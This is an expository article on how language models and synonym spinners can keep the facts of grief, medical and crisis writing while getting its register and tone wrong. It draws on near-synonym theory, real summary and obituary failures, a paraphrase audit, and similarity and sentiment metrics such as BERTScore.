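# Register and tone failures when language models paraphrase grief, medical and crisis writing

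## What a word conveys besides its literal meaning

A language model can keep every fact in a paraphrase and still hurt the reader, because words that name the same thing differ in formality, warmth and the attitude they imply. For example, if a woman writes that her father died and the model changes "died" to "expired", the fact is the same, but the new word sounds impersonal because it is also used for things like permits. This is a tone error, a wording that is close to the original in literal meaning but conveys an attitude or register unsuited to the situation. Such errors matter most in writing about grief, illness and danger to life. Few studies have directly tested paraphrase of this kind of writing, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks such as general rewriting, summarising and replying.

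A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeatedly making this prediction and adding the result to the text. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

In preference training, a later stage, developers collect judgements of which of two answers is better and adjust the model towards the better ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the judges would, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the language model directly on the judgements, without a reward model.

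Neither stage requires anyone to write down what separates "died" from "expired". Linguists have tried to, mostly with human speakers in mind.

### One death, seven wordings

The entries below compare "died" in the sentence "My father died on Sunday" with six substitutes, though speakers will differ over some entries.

| Wording | What it keeps | Formality | Attitude | Clarity | Where it would be right |
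|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| died | (the original) | Neutral | Plain | Full | Almost anywhere |
| passed away | The death and the day | Polite | Gentle | Clear to most adults, less so to a child | A death notice, a message to an acquaintance |
| expired | The death and the day | Technical | Detached | Clear on a ward, odd elsewhere | A note between clinicians |
| is deceased | The death, but not the day | Official | Impersonal | Clear | A bank or probate form |
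| perished | The death and the day | Literary or journalistic | Grave | Clear, but hints at a disaster | A report of a fire or shipwreck |
| was lost | The day, and perhaps the death | Neutral | Sorrowful | Poor: he may be missing | A death at sea, talk among people who already know |
| kicked the bucket | The death and the day | Slang | Flippant | Clear to most native speakers | A joke between old friends |

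Replacing "died" with "is deceased" or "perished" changes more than the mood. "Is deceased" describes a state rather than an event, so "My father is deceased on Sunday" is ungrammatical, and a paraphraser has to drop the date or move it elsewhere. "Perished" suggests a disaster, such as a fire, that the original didn't mention.

The denotation of a word is its literal meaning, which stays the same from one context to the next. When "expired" is used of a man, its denotation is roughly that his life ended. Connotation is the attitude or association a word carries beyond its denotation. Register is the variety of language that fits a situation, such as clinical notes, a eulogy or a text to a friend. Tone is the attitude a text conveys towards its reader and subject. Register and tone are easy to confuse. A nurse who writes "expired" in a chart is using a normal register and means no disrespect.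 In a letter to the man's widow, the same word would make the tone cold because it doesn't fit the register.

### Near-synonyms

*Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice* (Edmonds and Hirst, 2002) gives a detailed account of near-synonyms, words that name almost the same thing but differ in attitude, formality or usual setting. Languages have many of these but very few absolute synonyms, which could replace each other in any context without changing truth or effect. Even swapping "groundhog" for "woodchuck" alters the style. Linguists still hold a similar view. *The power of context* (2026), a study of near-synonyms in Hindi, starts from the principle that any difference in form should bring a difference in meaning, and allows exceptions mainly in slang and in pairs of foreign and native terms.

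Edmonds and Hirst sort the differences into four broad kinds, with 35 subcategories. Denotational differences include what a word hints at as well as what it strictly means. "Error" suggests guilt more than "mistake" does, and "perished" suggests a disaster. Stylistic differences involve formality or force, as with "drunk" and "inebriated", or "died" and "expired". Expressive differences concern the speaker's attitude or feeling. "Skinny" is a criticism where "slim" is a compliment, and "daddy" is more intimate than "father", so a paraphrase of "My daddy died on Sunday" that keeps "died" can still sound colder if it changes "daddy" to "father". Structural differences limit which words a word can be used with. "Pass away" is used for people and perhaps pets, but not for cattle.

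It is harder to say what near-synonyms share. The linguist Alan Cruse distinguished pairs that can be swapped without affecting the truth of a sentence, such as "violin" and "fiddle", from pairs that alter it a little, such as "misty" and "foggy". Edmonds and Hirst object that this boundary depends on how finely the words are described. Any two words are synonyms if the description is coarse enough, since each denotes a thing of some sort, and no two are if it is fine enough. They therefore fix a level of detail at which near-synonyms share one coarse concept, roughly one that other languages also have words for, and differ only in finer details. Those details are contrasts between neighbouring words. Nobody can say how severe "mistake" is on its own, only that it is a milder criticism than "blunder".

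By this account, "died" and "expired" express the same concept, so a check that compares only concepts will pass either word. "Expired" sounds cold only in contrast to "died," which the writer could have used.

Writing down those contrasts between near-synonyms is slow work. Edmonds's earlier paper, *Choosing the Word Most Typical in Context Using a Lexical Co-occurrence Network*, tried to avoid it by using statistics. His program learned which words tend to appear near each other in the 1989 *Wall Street Journal*, then filled gaps in sentences with the near-synonym most typical of the context. For "error", "mistake" and "oversight", it matched the newspaper's choice 48.9% of the time, compared with 33.5% for always picking the most common of the three. Edmonds called this weaker than full lexical choice, because the most typical word is not necessarily the best one. The same caveat applies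 to language models, which also learn words from the contexts they appear in, but from far more text.

### How often synonyms differ

Allaway and McKeown (2020), in *A Unified Feature Representation for Lexical Connotations*, measured how often synonyms differ in connotation. They built a lexicon, a machine-readable word list, that labels English nouns and adjectives on six aspects: social value (whether society prizes the thing), politeness, impact (whether it does good or harm), factuality (whether it is tangible), sentiment, and associated emotions such as sadness or trust. They used rules to convert entries from older lexicons into these labels, so "cancerous" is labelled negative in sentiment and "commendable" is labelled polite. Of 2,216 pairs of synonyms, 74.3% differed on at least one aspect. For instance, "weariness" and "fatigue" both have a negative impact, but only "weariness"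 is associated with sadness.

That figure includes differences that have little to do with tone. Factuality counts as an aspect, so "post" and "position" differ because one is more tangible. On average, 79% of the differences are between a neutral label and a non-neutral one. Pairs with opposite labels, such as "relentless" and "persistent", are the exception.

The lexicon is also least reliable at separating neutral words from non-neutral ones. Nine researchers labelled 350 words by hand on four of the aspects, and their majority label matched the lexicon's 64.2% of the time. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.368, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the mismatches were between neutral and a non-neutral label, so some of the 74.3% is probably labelling noise. However, the researchers chose non-neutral labels more often than the lexicon did, so the lexicon may also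 miss real differences.

The lexicon leaves out verbs, so the figure does not cover "died" and "expired". It is decent evidence that synonyms usually differ in some connotation, but weak evidence about how many of those differences would bother a reader. The nine researchers agreed least about politeness, the aspect that includes formality (0.381 on a related measure, against 0.699 for social value), so it will probably be hard to find a single right answer about how formal a word is.

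### Register as language fitted to a situation

How formal a word sounds depends on where it appears. The linguist Michael Halliday defined register as "a variety of language, corresponding to a variety of situation", and described situations by their field, tenor and mode. Field is the activity or subject, tenor is the participants and their relationship, and mode is the channel, such as speech or writing. Lukin, Moore and colleagues (2011), in *Halliday's model of register revisited and explored*, stress that for Halliday a register is a pattern of meanings that all three evoke together, and that he did not expect to derive any particular sentence from them. A hospital discharge summary and a text to a sister can share a field, the father's death, but they differ in tenor and mode, which is enough to make "deceased" normal in the summary and bizarre in the text.

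Lukin and colleagues quote Ruqaiya Hasan, another linguist in Halliday's school, on how the relation works in both directions. A speaker goes from situation to meaning to wording, and a listener works from the wording back to the situation. This would explain why a single verb can hurt a reader so much. A son who reads "expired" pictures a place where somebody would write that, such as a ward or a records office, where he is the next of kin on a form.

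Douglas Biber studied register by counting linguistic features. According to *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), his 1988 study used 67 features and texts from 23 registers, and he interpreted groups of features that occur together as six dimensions. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its features. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes the first dimension as running from involved to informational production, and the second from narrative to non-narrative discourse. A message full of "I" and "you" falls near the involved end of the first dimension, and a pathology report falls near the informational end. Replacing "died" with "expired" would hardly change a text's scores, because they describe the whole text and both words are past-tense verbs.

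*What is a register?* (Biber and Egbert, 2023) loosens Biber's earlier idea of a register, proposing that registers are categories a culture recognises, such as the obituary or the business letter, rather than categories scientists define. Texts vary within a register, and some belong to none. A frightened person's late-night message to a chatbot may well belong to none, which would leave a paraphraser with no standard form to aim at.

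### Why no word is wrong everywhere

A euphemism is a milder word used in place of a direct one, such as "passed away" for "died". A dysphemism is a harsher word used in place of a neutral one, such as "kicked the bucket". Allan (2012), in *X-phemism and creativity*, tells them apart with a default test, in which the dysphemism is the expression one would avoid when speaking politely to a casual acquaintance of the opposite sex, in a formal situation and a middle-class setting. The test is rather dated, but it sorts most of the seven wordings sensibly. It does not flag "expired", which is not rude but is still wrong for the daughter, so a filter for offensive language would not catch the error.

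The test is only a default, because people also use dysphemistic expressions to show intimacy, as Allan notes. A widow who says that the old devil finally kicked the bucket may be speaking with great affection, but a stranger who repeats her phrase back to her would not convey the same affection. Burridge argues in *Euphemism and Language Change* that there is never an "Everyman's euphemism", because no taboo holds for all people, times and contexts. She observes that hospital staff who deal with dying every day use euphemisms among themselves partly to make the job bearable and partly to build rapport. The addressee matters as much as the speaker. eCampusOntario's *Language, Power, and Privilege* contrasts "poop" and "shit", which name the same substance. An adult who shouts "poop" after breaking a toe offends nobody, but an adult who uses "shit" when asking a small child about the toilet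 will offend many.

Words can carry connotations of their own. Burridge concedes that ordinary speakers hear "pass away" as euphemistic and "croak" as the opposite, even without context. She cites a British survey in which people easily rated the strength of 28 swearwords in isolation. A word seems to have a default connotation that context can override, though some defaults are hard to change.

Mild wording is not a safe default either. Allan expects people to prefer a euphemism where the taboo is strong or where someone in the conversation has an emotional stake, which describes most talk with the bereaved. But Burridge gives examples of medical jargon that uses mild wording to conceal, such as "negative patient care outcome" for a death. The British end-of-life charity Marie Curie, in *Poll reveals over 50 different euphemisms for death*, advises that direct language can help more in clinical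 settings, with children and with people who have learning disabilities. Allan and the charity differ partly because Allan describes what spares feelings between adults who already understand each other, while the charity is concerned with people who may not grasp that anyone has died.

Listeners take a speaker's choice of word as a sign of attitude. Allan (2016), in *Pragmatics in language change and lexical creativity*, traces both euphemism and dysphemism to the speaker's wish to be seen to take a certain stance. Readers will look for that stance whether or not anyone held it, so it is little comfort to them that a model intended none.

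People mostly choose their words by listening to the other person. The Conversation's *Passed away, kicked the bucket, pushing up daisies* describes how participants in an online course about death said they talked about it. Some knew many euphemisms, such as "kicked the bucket", that they would never use for fear of giving offence. Even health professionals who were comfortable with plain language often switched to "passed away" in some situations. Many participants followed the other person's wording and used euphemisms when that person did. A model paraphrasing "My father died on Sunday" can likewise follow the writer's wording and keep "died".

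## How a paraphrasing system picks a word and goes wrong

The simplest paraphrasing programs, called spinners, replace words with synonyms from a thesaurus, regardless of writer, reader or occasion. People often use them to keep copied text from being traced. Language models choose words differently, but a spinner's mistakes are easier to follow.

### Swapping words without context

In September 2023, Microsoft's news portal MSN carried an obituary of the former basketball player Brandon Hunter headlined "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". Tangermann reported in *Microsoft Publishes Garbled AI Article Calling Tragically Deceased NBA Player "Useless"* that it came from a publisher called Race Track and followed the structure of a story on the celebrity news site TMZ. Scientific American identified a more direct source, an obituary on the small website TalkBasket.net headlined "Brandon Hunter dead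 at 42". The table below pairs words from the earlier stories with their replacements, some of which The Daily Beast quoted.

| Original | Replacement | Where the two do match |
|---|---|---|
| dead | useless | A dead battery |
| passed (away) | handed (away) | Passing somebody the salt |
| games | video games | Games on sale in a shop |
| game | recreation | A game as a pastime |
| points | factors | Points for and against a plan |
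| forward | ahead | Moving forward |
| pick | decide | Picking a colour |

The entry for "passed" is an inference, but "handed away" makes little sense as a version of anything else. Each replacement is a reasonable synonym for some sense of the original word, but the program evidently didn't check which sense applied. "Useless" did the most harm because the headline still makes sense, as an insult. Deccan Herald quoted a reader who seemed to think the insult was deliberate and replied that Hunter "was not useless you evil, rotten ghouls".

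Nobody has confirmed what software produced the article. Microsoft removed it and promised better checks on its partners' content, but did not name a program. Tangermann called it "seemingly AI-generated", while Scientific American argued that a spinner was responsible. The phrase "Ohio males's basketball coach" supports the spinner explanation, because replacing "men" with "males" and leaving the "'s" alone would produce it. One reader concluded from the obituary that "AI should not be writing obituaries", but a language model would be unlikely to write that phrase, so the obituary is poor evidence about language models.

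A second round of spinning can take a word further from its source. AIPressRoom published what looks like a spun copy of Tangermann's follow-up, *MSN Deletes Plagiarized, Incoherent AI Articles, Then Continues Cranking Out More*. In the copy, "useless at 42" became "ineffective at 42". "Useless" is a synonym of "dead" in one sense, and "ineffective" is a synonym of "useless", but "ineffective" has nothing to do with dying.

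Spinners have left similar errors in medical research. In *Tortured phrases* (2021), Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov gave that name to the odd substitutes for established terms that they found in published papers. When they ran the correct terms through Spinbot, a free spinner, it produced the same substitutes, turning "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness", "man-made brainpower" or "computerized reasoning".

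Fraudsters paraphrase stolen text to get past plagiarism detectors, producing phrases such as "bosom peril" for breast cancer and "kidney disappointment" for kidney failure (Hautemulle, *Guillaume Cabanac tracks fake science*, 2022). "Bosom peril" is wrong in both sense and register, because "peril" doesn't mean cancer and oncologists write "breast" rather than "bosom". By 2025 a screening program had flagged more than 18,000 papers containing at least five different "tortured phrases" like these, according to *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025). Journals had retracted only about 2,900 of them.

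Some people now blame tortured phrases on language models. The publisher Sage did so when it retracted a 2022 paper on coronary artery plaques that used "cardiovascular breakdown" for "heart failure" and, apparently, "dreariness" for "morbidity". Cabanac objected that he could reproduce such phrases with Spinbot but not with language models. The paper also came out months before ChatGPT. Sage corrected its retraction notice in January 2026, according to Retraction Watch's February 2026 report, *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer*.

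### How a language model chooses the next word

Language models take account of the surrounding words, so they rarely produce tortured phrases. Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024), in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, used this ability to catch spinners. They hid words in a text, had the language model SciBERT estimate how likely each hidden word was given the rest, and flagged phrases that contained an improbable word. This caught about 87% of the tortured phrases, but nearly four in ten of the phrases it flagged were legitimate terms such as "brain tumor".

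A chat model makes a similar estimate, but it writes from left to right and can only use what comes before the gap. When it paraphrases, that means the source text, the instruction and whatever it has written so far. From these it calculates a score for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

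Here $z_i$ is the score of word $i$, $e$ is about 2.718, and the sum runs over every word in the vocabulary. $T$ is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. The exponentials make every value positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software usually draws the next word at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose a woman asks a model to reword "My father died on Sunday", and it has so far written "My father". Suppose also that only three words can come next, with invented scores of 2 for "passed", 1 for "died" and 0 for "expired". At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 67% for "passed", 24% for "died" and 9% for "expired", so the model would write "expired" about once in eleven attempts.

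Halving the temperature to 0.5 widens the gaps, and "expired" falls below 2%. Doubling it to 2 narrows them, and "expired" rises to about 19%. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the word with the highest score. A low temperature protects against an unlucky draw, but it doesn't help if the wrong word has the highest score.

The scores depend on the information the model has about the reader and the occasion. The next table, which also uses invented scores, shows how that information could change the ranking at a temperature of 1.

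| Next word | No reader mentioned | "This is for my six-year-old" | Hospital notes earlier in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| passed | 2 (67%) | 2 (27%) | −1 (1%) |
| died | 1 (24%) | 3 (72%) | 2 (27%) |
| expired | 0 (9%) | −1 (1%) | 3 (72%) |

If the woman doesn't mention a reader, "passed" ranks first, which would suit a message to most adults. "Died" would be clearer for a six-year-old, but the model can't account for a child she hasn't mentioned. In the last column, she has pasted in her father's hospital notes to ask what they mean, then asked for help with a message without saying that it is for her aunt. The notes are now the strongest clue to the register, and they suggest the wrong one. Lowering the temperature here would make "expired" more likely.

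A bad word choice can also affect what follows, because the model uses the words it has already written to predict the next one. After writing "expired", it is probably more likely to continue with "the deceased" than with "Dad". The model's word scores come from training, including preference training, which can raise the scores of words that judges liked.

### Kinds of failure

Context usually makes clear which sense of a word is meant, but a paraphrase can go wrong in other ways. Several of the examples below come from *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025), for which people checked thousands of paraphrases by two language models.

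- Wrong sense: the substitute matches a different meaning of the word, as "useless" did. Language models sometimes do this too. One of the two, DeepSeek-V3.1, rewrote a family's need for "a new roommate" as a need for "a novel lodger".
- Harsher word: the substitute adds blame or contempt. Two people who had "missed a lot of work" became people who had "avoided" it. Somebody who missed work may have been in hospital, but somebody who avoided it sounds lazy.
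- Colder register: the substitute belongs in a more official kind of text. A friend's "difficult break-up" became a "distressing relationship dissolution".
- Softening that hides a fact: the milder wording leaves the reader with a false impression. Tech Issues Today reported one iPhone user's complaint that an email about a relative's funeral had come up in summary as "critically ill". It is impossible to tell from the complaint whether the model softened the news or misread it.
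- Added cheer: the paraphrase brings in a brightness that the writer didn't express. To invent an example, "We scattered her ashes yesterday" might become "We gave her a wonderful send-off yesterday!"
- Compression that strips tact: a shorter version keeps the news and drops the words that prepared the reader for it or showed some feeling. TechSpot (2024) reported that an iPhone had condensed a break-up into "No longer in a relationship; wants belongings from the apartment."

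A poor word choice can change both tone and meaning. "Avoided" is harsher than "missed", and it also implies that the absence was deliberate. One of the models changed "started dealing with depression" to "started handling depression" in a description of a student. This is a smaller change, but it could suggest that the student was coping. A reader who knew the student might object to that more than to "novel lodger", which is merely silly.

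### Two Apple summaries

The break-up summary appeared in October 2024, when Apple was testing Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, including one that condenses incoming messages into a short notification. Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, understood that a small Apple model generates these summaries on the phone. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes an Apple model with about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), which is small for a language model. Summarising also differs from paraphrasing because a summary is supposed to leave things out.

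The recipient, a software developer in New York, got the news on his birthday. According to Latin Times (2024), he said the original texts were roughly "i can't believe you just did that", then "we're done", then a demand for her "stuff". The summary is accurate about the break-up and the belongings, but it leaves out the reproach and every "I", "you" and "we", and it changes "stuff" to "belongings". These changes make it read like a case file and move it from involved towards informational language on Biber's first dimension.

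Shibu, in *'Unreal and Dystopian'*, quotes him as saying that the summary added a distance that "wasn't a bad thing", but that more than anything it felt unreal and dystopian. Some coldness may be welcome when the original message is angry. But a long, gentle message ending the same relationship could have produced the same ten-word summary, and the coldness would then be harder to defend.

Later that month a man posted Apple's summary of a message from his mother. TechSpot reported that she had written "That hike almost killed me!" The summary turned this into "attempted suicide", according to The Verge's *Apple's AI summary mangled a BBC headline about Luigi Mangione* (2024). The model seems to have taken the idiom literally, but even read literally, the message describes an accident, and the summary added an intention to die. TechSpot also described a message saying that a personal trainer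 had "killed" the writer, and its summary began "Trainer allegedly killed".

A check that compared facts would catch the summary of the hike, which was false, but pass the summary of the break-up, which was accurate. Apple's changes mostly concerned factual errors. Heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* reported that Apple promised an update to make clear which text was a summary, after the BBC complained about false headlines. Gizmodo's *Apple's Notifications Summaries Were So Bad It's Just Turning Them Off* (2025) reported that a test version switched off summaries for news apps and put the remaining ones in italics. Gadget Hacks reported that the news summaries later returned with a red warning that they might be wrong. A warning may stop a son from believing that his mother attempted suicide, but it doesn't fix the tone of an accurate summary.

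### What annotators found in controlled paraphrases

The audit by Chataigner and colleagues gives rates for such errors, though in ordinary sentences, few of them about distress. Press stories can't show how common the errors are, because people post the worst ones. The researchers were testing whether language models answer a question differently when someone rewords it, so they first had to check that the rewordings were sound. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 rewrite short scenes from a test of gender bias, such as two people consoling a friend. They gave five instructions, one to replace adjectives and verbs with synonyms, one to use more formal English, and three to change grammar or dialect. Annotators then judged whether each of 4,452 paraphrases followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural.

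The annotators accepted 76.7% of GPT-4o's synonym paraphrases and 62.3% of DeepSeek's. Of GPT-4o's errors, 57.9% concerned naturalness, which for this task meant how well the synonym fit its context, and 40.7% concerned meaning. DeepSeek made slightly more meaning errors than naturalness errors. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the errors did not come from random sampling. But they asked for up to five versions of each sentence, which probably led the models to choose stranger words once they had used the obvious ones.

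The rates for synonyms are only rough, because the annotators often disagreed about which synonyms were acceptable. Cohen's kappa between the two main annotators was 0.225 for GPT-4o's synonyms and 0.161 for DeepSeek's, not far above chance, and a third annotator settled the disagreements. For example, one annotator rejected the change from "missed" to "avoided" because it altered the meaning, while the other saw nothing wrong with it. Two of the three annotators were not native speakers of English, which may have added to the disagreement, but the nine researchers who labelled words for Allaway and McKeown also agreed poorly about politeness.

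Formal rewriting looked much better, with acceptance rates of 92.1% for GPT-4o and 88.7% for DeepSeek, and kappas above 0.75. But the annotators checked whether the result was fluent, formal English that kept the meaning, not whether formal English suited the occasion. In a sentence about a friend's difficult break-up, GPT-4o changed "experienced" to "gone through". The annotators marked this as an error because the instruction was to be more formal, although "gone through" is arguably the better way to talk about a friend.

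The annotators rejected "distressing relationship dissolution" as unnatural, but the researchers' automatic filter accepted it. The filter accepted a formal paraphrase if it was more formal than the original, similar enough in meaning, and not much less probable according to a language model. For synonyms, the annotators had rejected about a third of what the filter accepted.

The instructions were probably partly at fault. The prompt gave "Chris is slim" and "Chris is skinny" as an example of synonyms that preserve meaning, but Edmonds and Hirst use nearly the same contrast to show how near-synonyms differ in attitude. The prompt also told the models to return a sentence unchanged if it had no good synonyms, and neither model ever did. A system allowed to keep "died" may still replace it simply because it was asked to paraphrase.

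The audit also qualifies Cabanac's point about tortured phrases. A language model told to replace words one by one produced "novel lodger", which is the same sort of mistake, though not a garbled scientific term. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, since both of these models are well behind the current ones.

Neither the synonym instruction nor the formal one mentioned tone, but Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) used one that did. In *Gemma Needs Help*, they studied language models that produce distressed-sounding text after repeated criticism, and they had some of that text paraphrased so that its style wouldn't influence the comparison. They told Claude Sonnet 4 to preserve "the exact meaning and tone", keep the same level of formality and use different wording. Claude changed "I am incredibly frustrated with myself for the repeated errors" to "I'm extremely annoyed with myself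 for making these mistakes again".

"Annoyed" is usually milder than "frustrated". People are annoyed by a dripping tap, while frustration suggests that they have been trying to do something and can't. The paraphrase also became less formal, with "I'm" for "I am", but more emotional at the end, where "My apologies!" became "I'm so sorry!" These changes are small, and the researchers' own definition of frustration includes annoyance at obstacles. This is also only one pair of sentences, written by a machine about itself, and it would take a comparison of many rewrites to show whether models usually weaken feelings. But for someone who has spent weeks trying to get a dying parent into a hospice, "annoyed" would be a poor substitute for "frustrated". The instructions made the substitution hard to avoid because they required the same tone but different words.

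## How a change of tone is measured

Researchers need to score tone across many rewrites to find out whether models usually weaken feelings, as Claude did when it changed "frustrated" to "annoyed". The four main methods are similarity scores, word lists and classifiers, human raters, and model judges, which are language models that grade text. A useful method would detect one wrong word in an otherwise good paraphrase, such as "expired" in "My father expired on Sunday". Researchers developed most of these methods for other tasks, such as checking translations or grading chatbot replies, so the results below come from those tasks rather than from paraphrases of distressed writing.

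### Similarity scores

A similarity score is a single number for how alike two texts are, here the original and its paraphrase. Older measures count shared words. METEOR, a measure for machine translation, also accepts synonyms if a lexical database lists them together. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this fails. A translation with "happy" where the correct version had "cheerful" scored 0.46, while one with "happy" where the correct version had "sad" scored 0.48. The database did not list "happy" and "cheerful" together, so METEOR treated both pairs as mismatches.

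Newer measures compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for words or whole texts. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

The best-known measure of this sort is BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of that name. It pairs each word of the original with the most similar word in the paraphrase and averages the similarities, which gives the recall $R$. The same procedure starting from the paraphrase gives the precision $P$, and $F_1$ combines the two:

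$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\, s(a_i, b_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\, s(a_i, b_j) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_m$ are the words of the original, $b_1$ to $b_n$ are the words of the paraphrase, and $s(a_i, b_j)$ is the cosine similarity of two words.

Suppose a paraphrase of a 20-word message changes only "died" to "expired". If the other 19 words match perfectly and the two verbs have a similarity of 0.60, recall is (19 × 1 + 0.60) / 20 = 0.98, as are precision and $F_1$. In a 200-word letter, the same swap would score 0.998. The longer the text, the less one word affects the average, although it may be the only word the reader remembers. Real scores would be slightly lower, because a word's embedding also depends on its neighbours. A gentle paraphrase that reworded the whole message, with an average match of 0.90, would score lower than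 the near-copy with "expired".

Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that makes rare words count for more. If "died" counted five times as much as each other word, recall in the 20-word example would fall to 0.92. But a word gets less weight the more of the test's reference sentences contain it, so "died" would get a low weight in a collection of messages about bereavement, where it would be common. They also describe a way to rescale the scores, which spreads them out to make them easier to read but doesn't change their order.

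BERTScore improved on measures that count matching words. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", those measures scored "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to accept the reworded version. That tolerance of different wording makes it useful for evaluating translations but a poor check on tone.

BERTScore can miss even a reversed emotion. Saadany and colleagues found that Twitter's translation tool had turned "happiness" into "anger" when translating an Arabic tweet. The translation still scored 0.85, because every other word matched and the two nouns occur in similar contexts. A model that embeds whole sentences did somewhat better, giving the mistranslation 0.61 and a correct translation 0.79.

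Embedding models have improved since then, but the problem remains. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven models, some of them released in 2026. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings could tell positive from negative texts with up to 91.3% accuracy, so the embeddings contained the information. Yet cosine similarity separated the two groups by only 0.003 to 0.064. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports a similar result for single words, finding that models represent the difference between synonyms and antonyms internally but that cosine similarity reflects it poorly.

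Moghadasi also repaired the problem by training a small add-on with examples labelled for sentiment. In its compact form, the add-on lost 38 to 41 points on a standard test of similarity in meaning. Combining it with the original embedding cut the loss to between 2.4 and 12 points. Something similar might work for register, but somebody would first have to label many examples of cold and warm wording, because sentiment labels record whether wording is positive or negative, and "died" and "expired" don't differ in that way.

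Developers already use cosine similarity to check rewrites. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a working system that compared a rewritten instruction with the original and flagged it if their similarity fell below 0.60. The system approved every rewrite in the test, including all 56 with harmful changes as well as the faithful ones. One harmful rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The system was especially bad at ranking changes that make an instruction milder, such as "must" to "should".

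Frias attributes the failure to how people write. Reversing a sentence's meaning often takes one word, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly all of them, so a score that mostly reflects changes in wording can rank the reversal as closer to the original. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared similar numbers of words with the original, the two best of nine set-ups ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. The test sets had only ten pairs of each type per task, but the results suggest that good embeddings capture reversals of meaning to some extent.

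Training may discourage embedding models from capturing tone. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, changed one word at a time in 1,000 sentences and compared 60 embedding models. Which changes most affected a model's similarity scores depended largely on its training data. Most models trained on paraphrases gave low similarity to antonyms and negations, while negation barely changed the scores of models trained on questions and answers. All the synonyms in the test were supposed to preserve meaning, including "illegitimate" for "illegal". By that standard, a model should give "died" and "expired" almost the same embedding, despite their difference in tone.

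These measures are still in use, and *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) lists BERTScore among the standard ways to check whether a message has kept its meaning. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed automatic measures of text quality and found that their agreement with human judgments varies with the task and the data. A measure's good record in translation is therefore weak evidence that it will work on condolence letters.

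### Emotion lexicons and formality scorers

An emotion lexicon is a list of words with scores for the feelings they carry. A program looks up each word in a text and combines the scores, so a single word can change the result a great deal. SentiWords, the lexicon that Saadany and colleagues used, covers about 155,000 words and gives each a positive or negative score that ignores context.

They used it to correct similarity scores. Their method sets aside the words that match in the two texts and finds the average sentiment of those left over in each, giving more weight to words with strong scores. It then reduces the similarity score according to the gap:

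$$p = \frac{|S_r - S_h|}{2} \qquad \text{Score} = C\,(1 - p)$$

$S_r$ is the sentiment of the leftover words in the correct translation, $S_h$ is the sentiment of the leftover words in the machine's translation, and $C$ is the original similarity score. "Happiness" scores 0.856 and "anger" scores −0.669, which makes $p$ 0.762 and lowers the BERTScore from 0.85 to 0.20.

The researchers tested this on 400 translated tweets, 300 of which had errors only in the words that carried sentiment. The correlation between BERTScore and human ratings rose from 0.39 to 0.59 (1 is perfect). That is a large gain, though the test set was mostly made up of the errors the method was designed to find.

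The lexicon-based correction missed some changes of tone. The tool translated a one-word tweet about a politician, "Prick", as "Sting". The translation lost the contempt but passed because both words have similar negative scores. A paraphrase that replaced "died" with "expired" would also pass if their scores were close. Another tweet asked "What is the benefit of me in this world", and the translation changed "of me" to "for me". The original sounds like despair, but the translation reads as a question about what the world has to offer. The correction missed this change because the lexicon treats most prepositions as neutral.

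A formality scorer is usually a classifier trained on sentences that people have rated as formal or informal. It gives each sentence a formality score. Comparing the scores of the original and the paraphrase could reveal a jump in formality, and "expired" might well cause one in a short sentence. But the score doesn't measure whether the new level of formality suits the occasion, which helps explain why the filter in Chataigner and colleagues' audit let "distressing relationship dissolution" through.

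### Detectors of stigmatising language

These detectors classify whether the wording of a sentence or medical note portrays the patient negatively. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, Sethi, Caskey and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters for this task and reported 97.2% accuracy on intensive-care notes. The source of the labels makes this result less impressive.

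The researchers first searched about two million notes for terms such as "addict" and "drunk", based on guidelines from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, and found 42,641 notes with at least one. They then applied rules about context, such as that a term might be acceptable if the note was quoting the patient, and an addiction specialist reviewed notes that didn't meet all the criteria. This process labelled 38,552 notes as stigmatising. Most of the notes labelled non-stigmatising, about 34,500 of them, were a random sample containing none of the listed terms.

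A note that insulted a patient in words missing from the list would therefore count as non-stigmatising, and a model that flagged it would be marked wrong. The specialist later reviewed 93 of the trained model's apparent false alarms and agreed with the model about ten.

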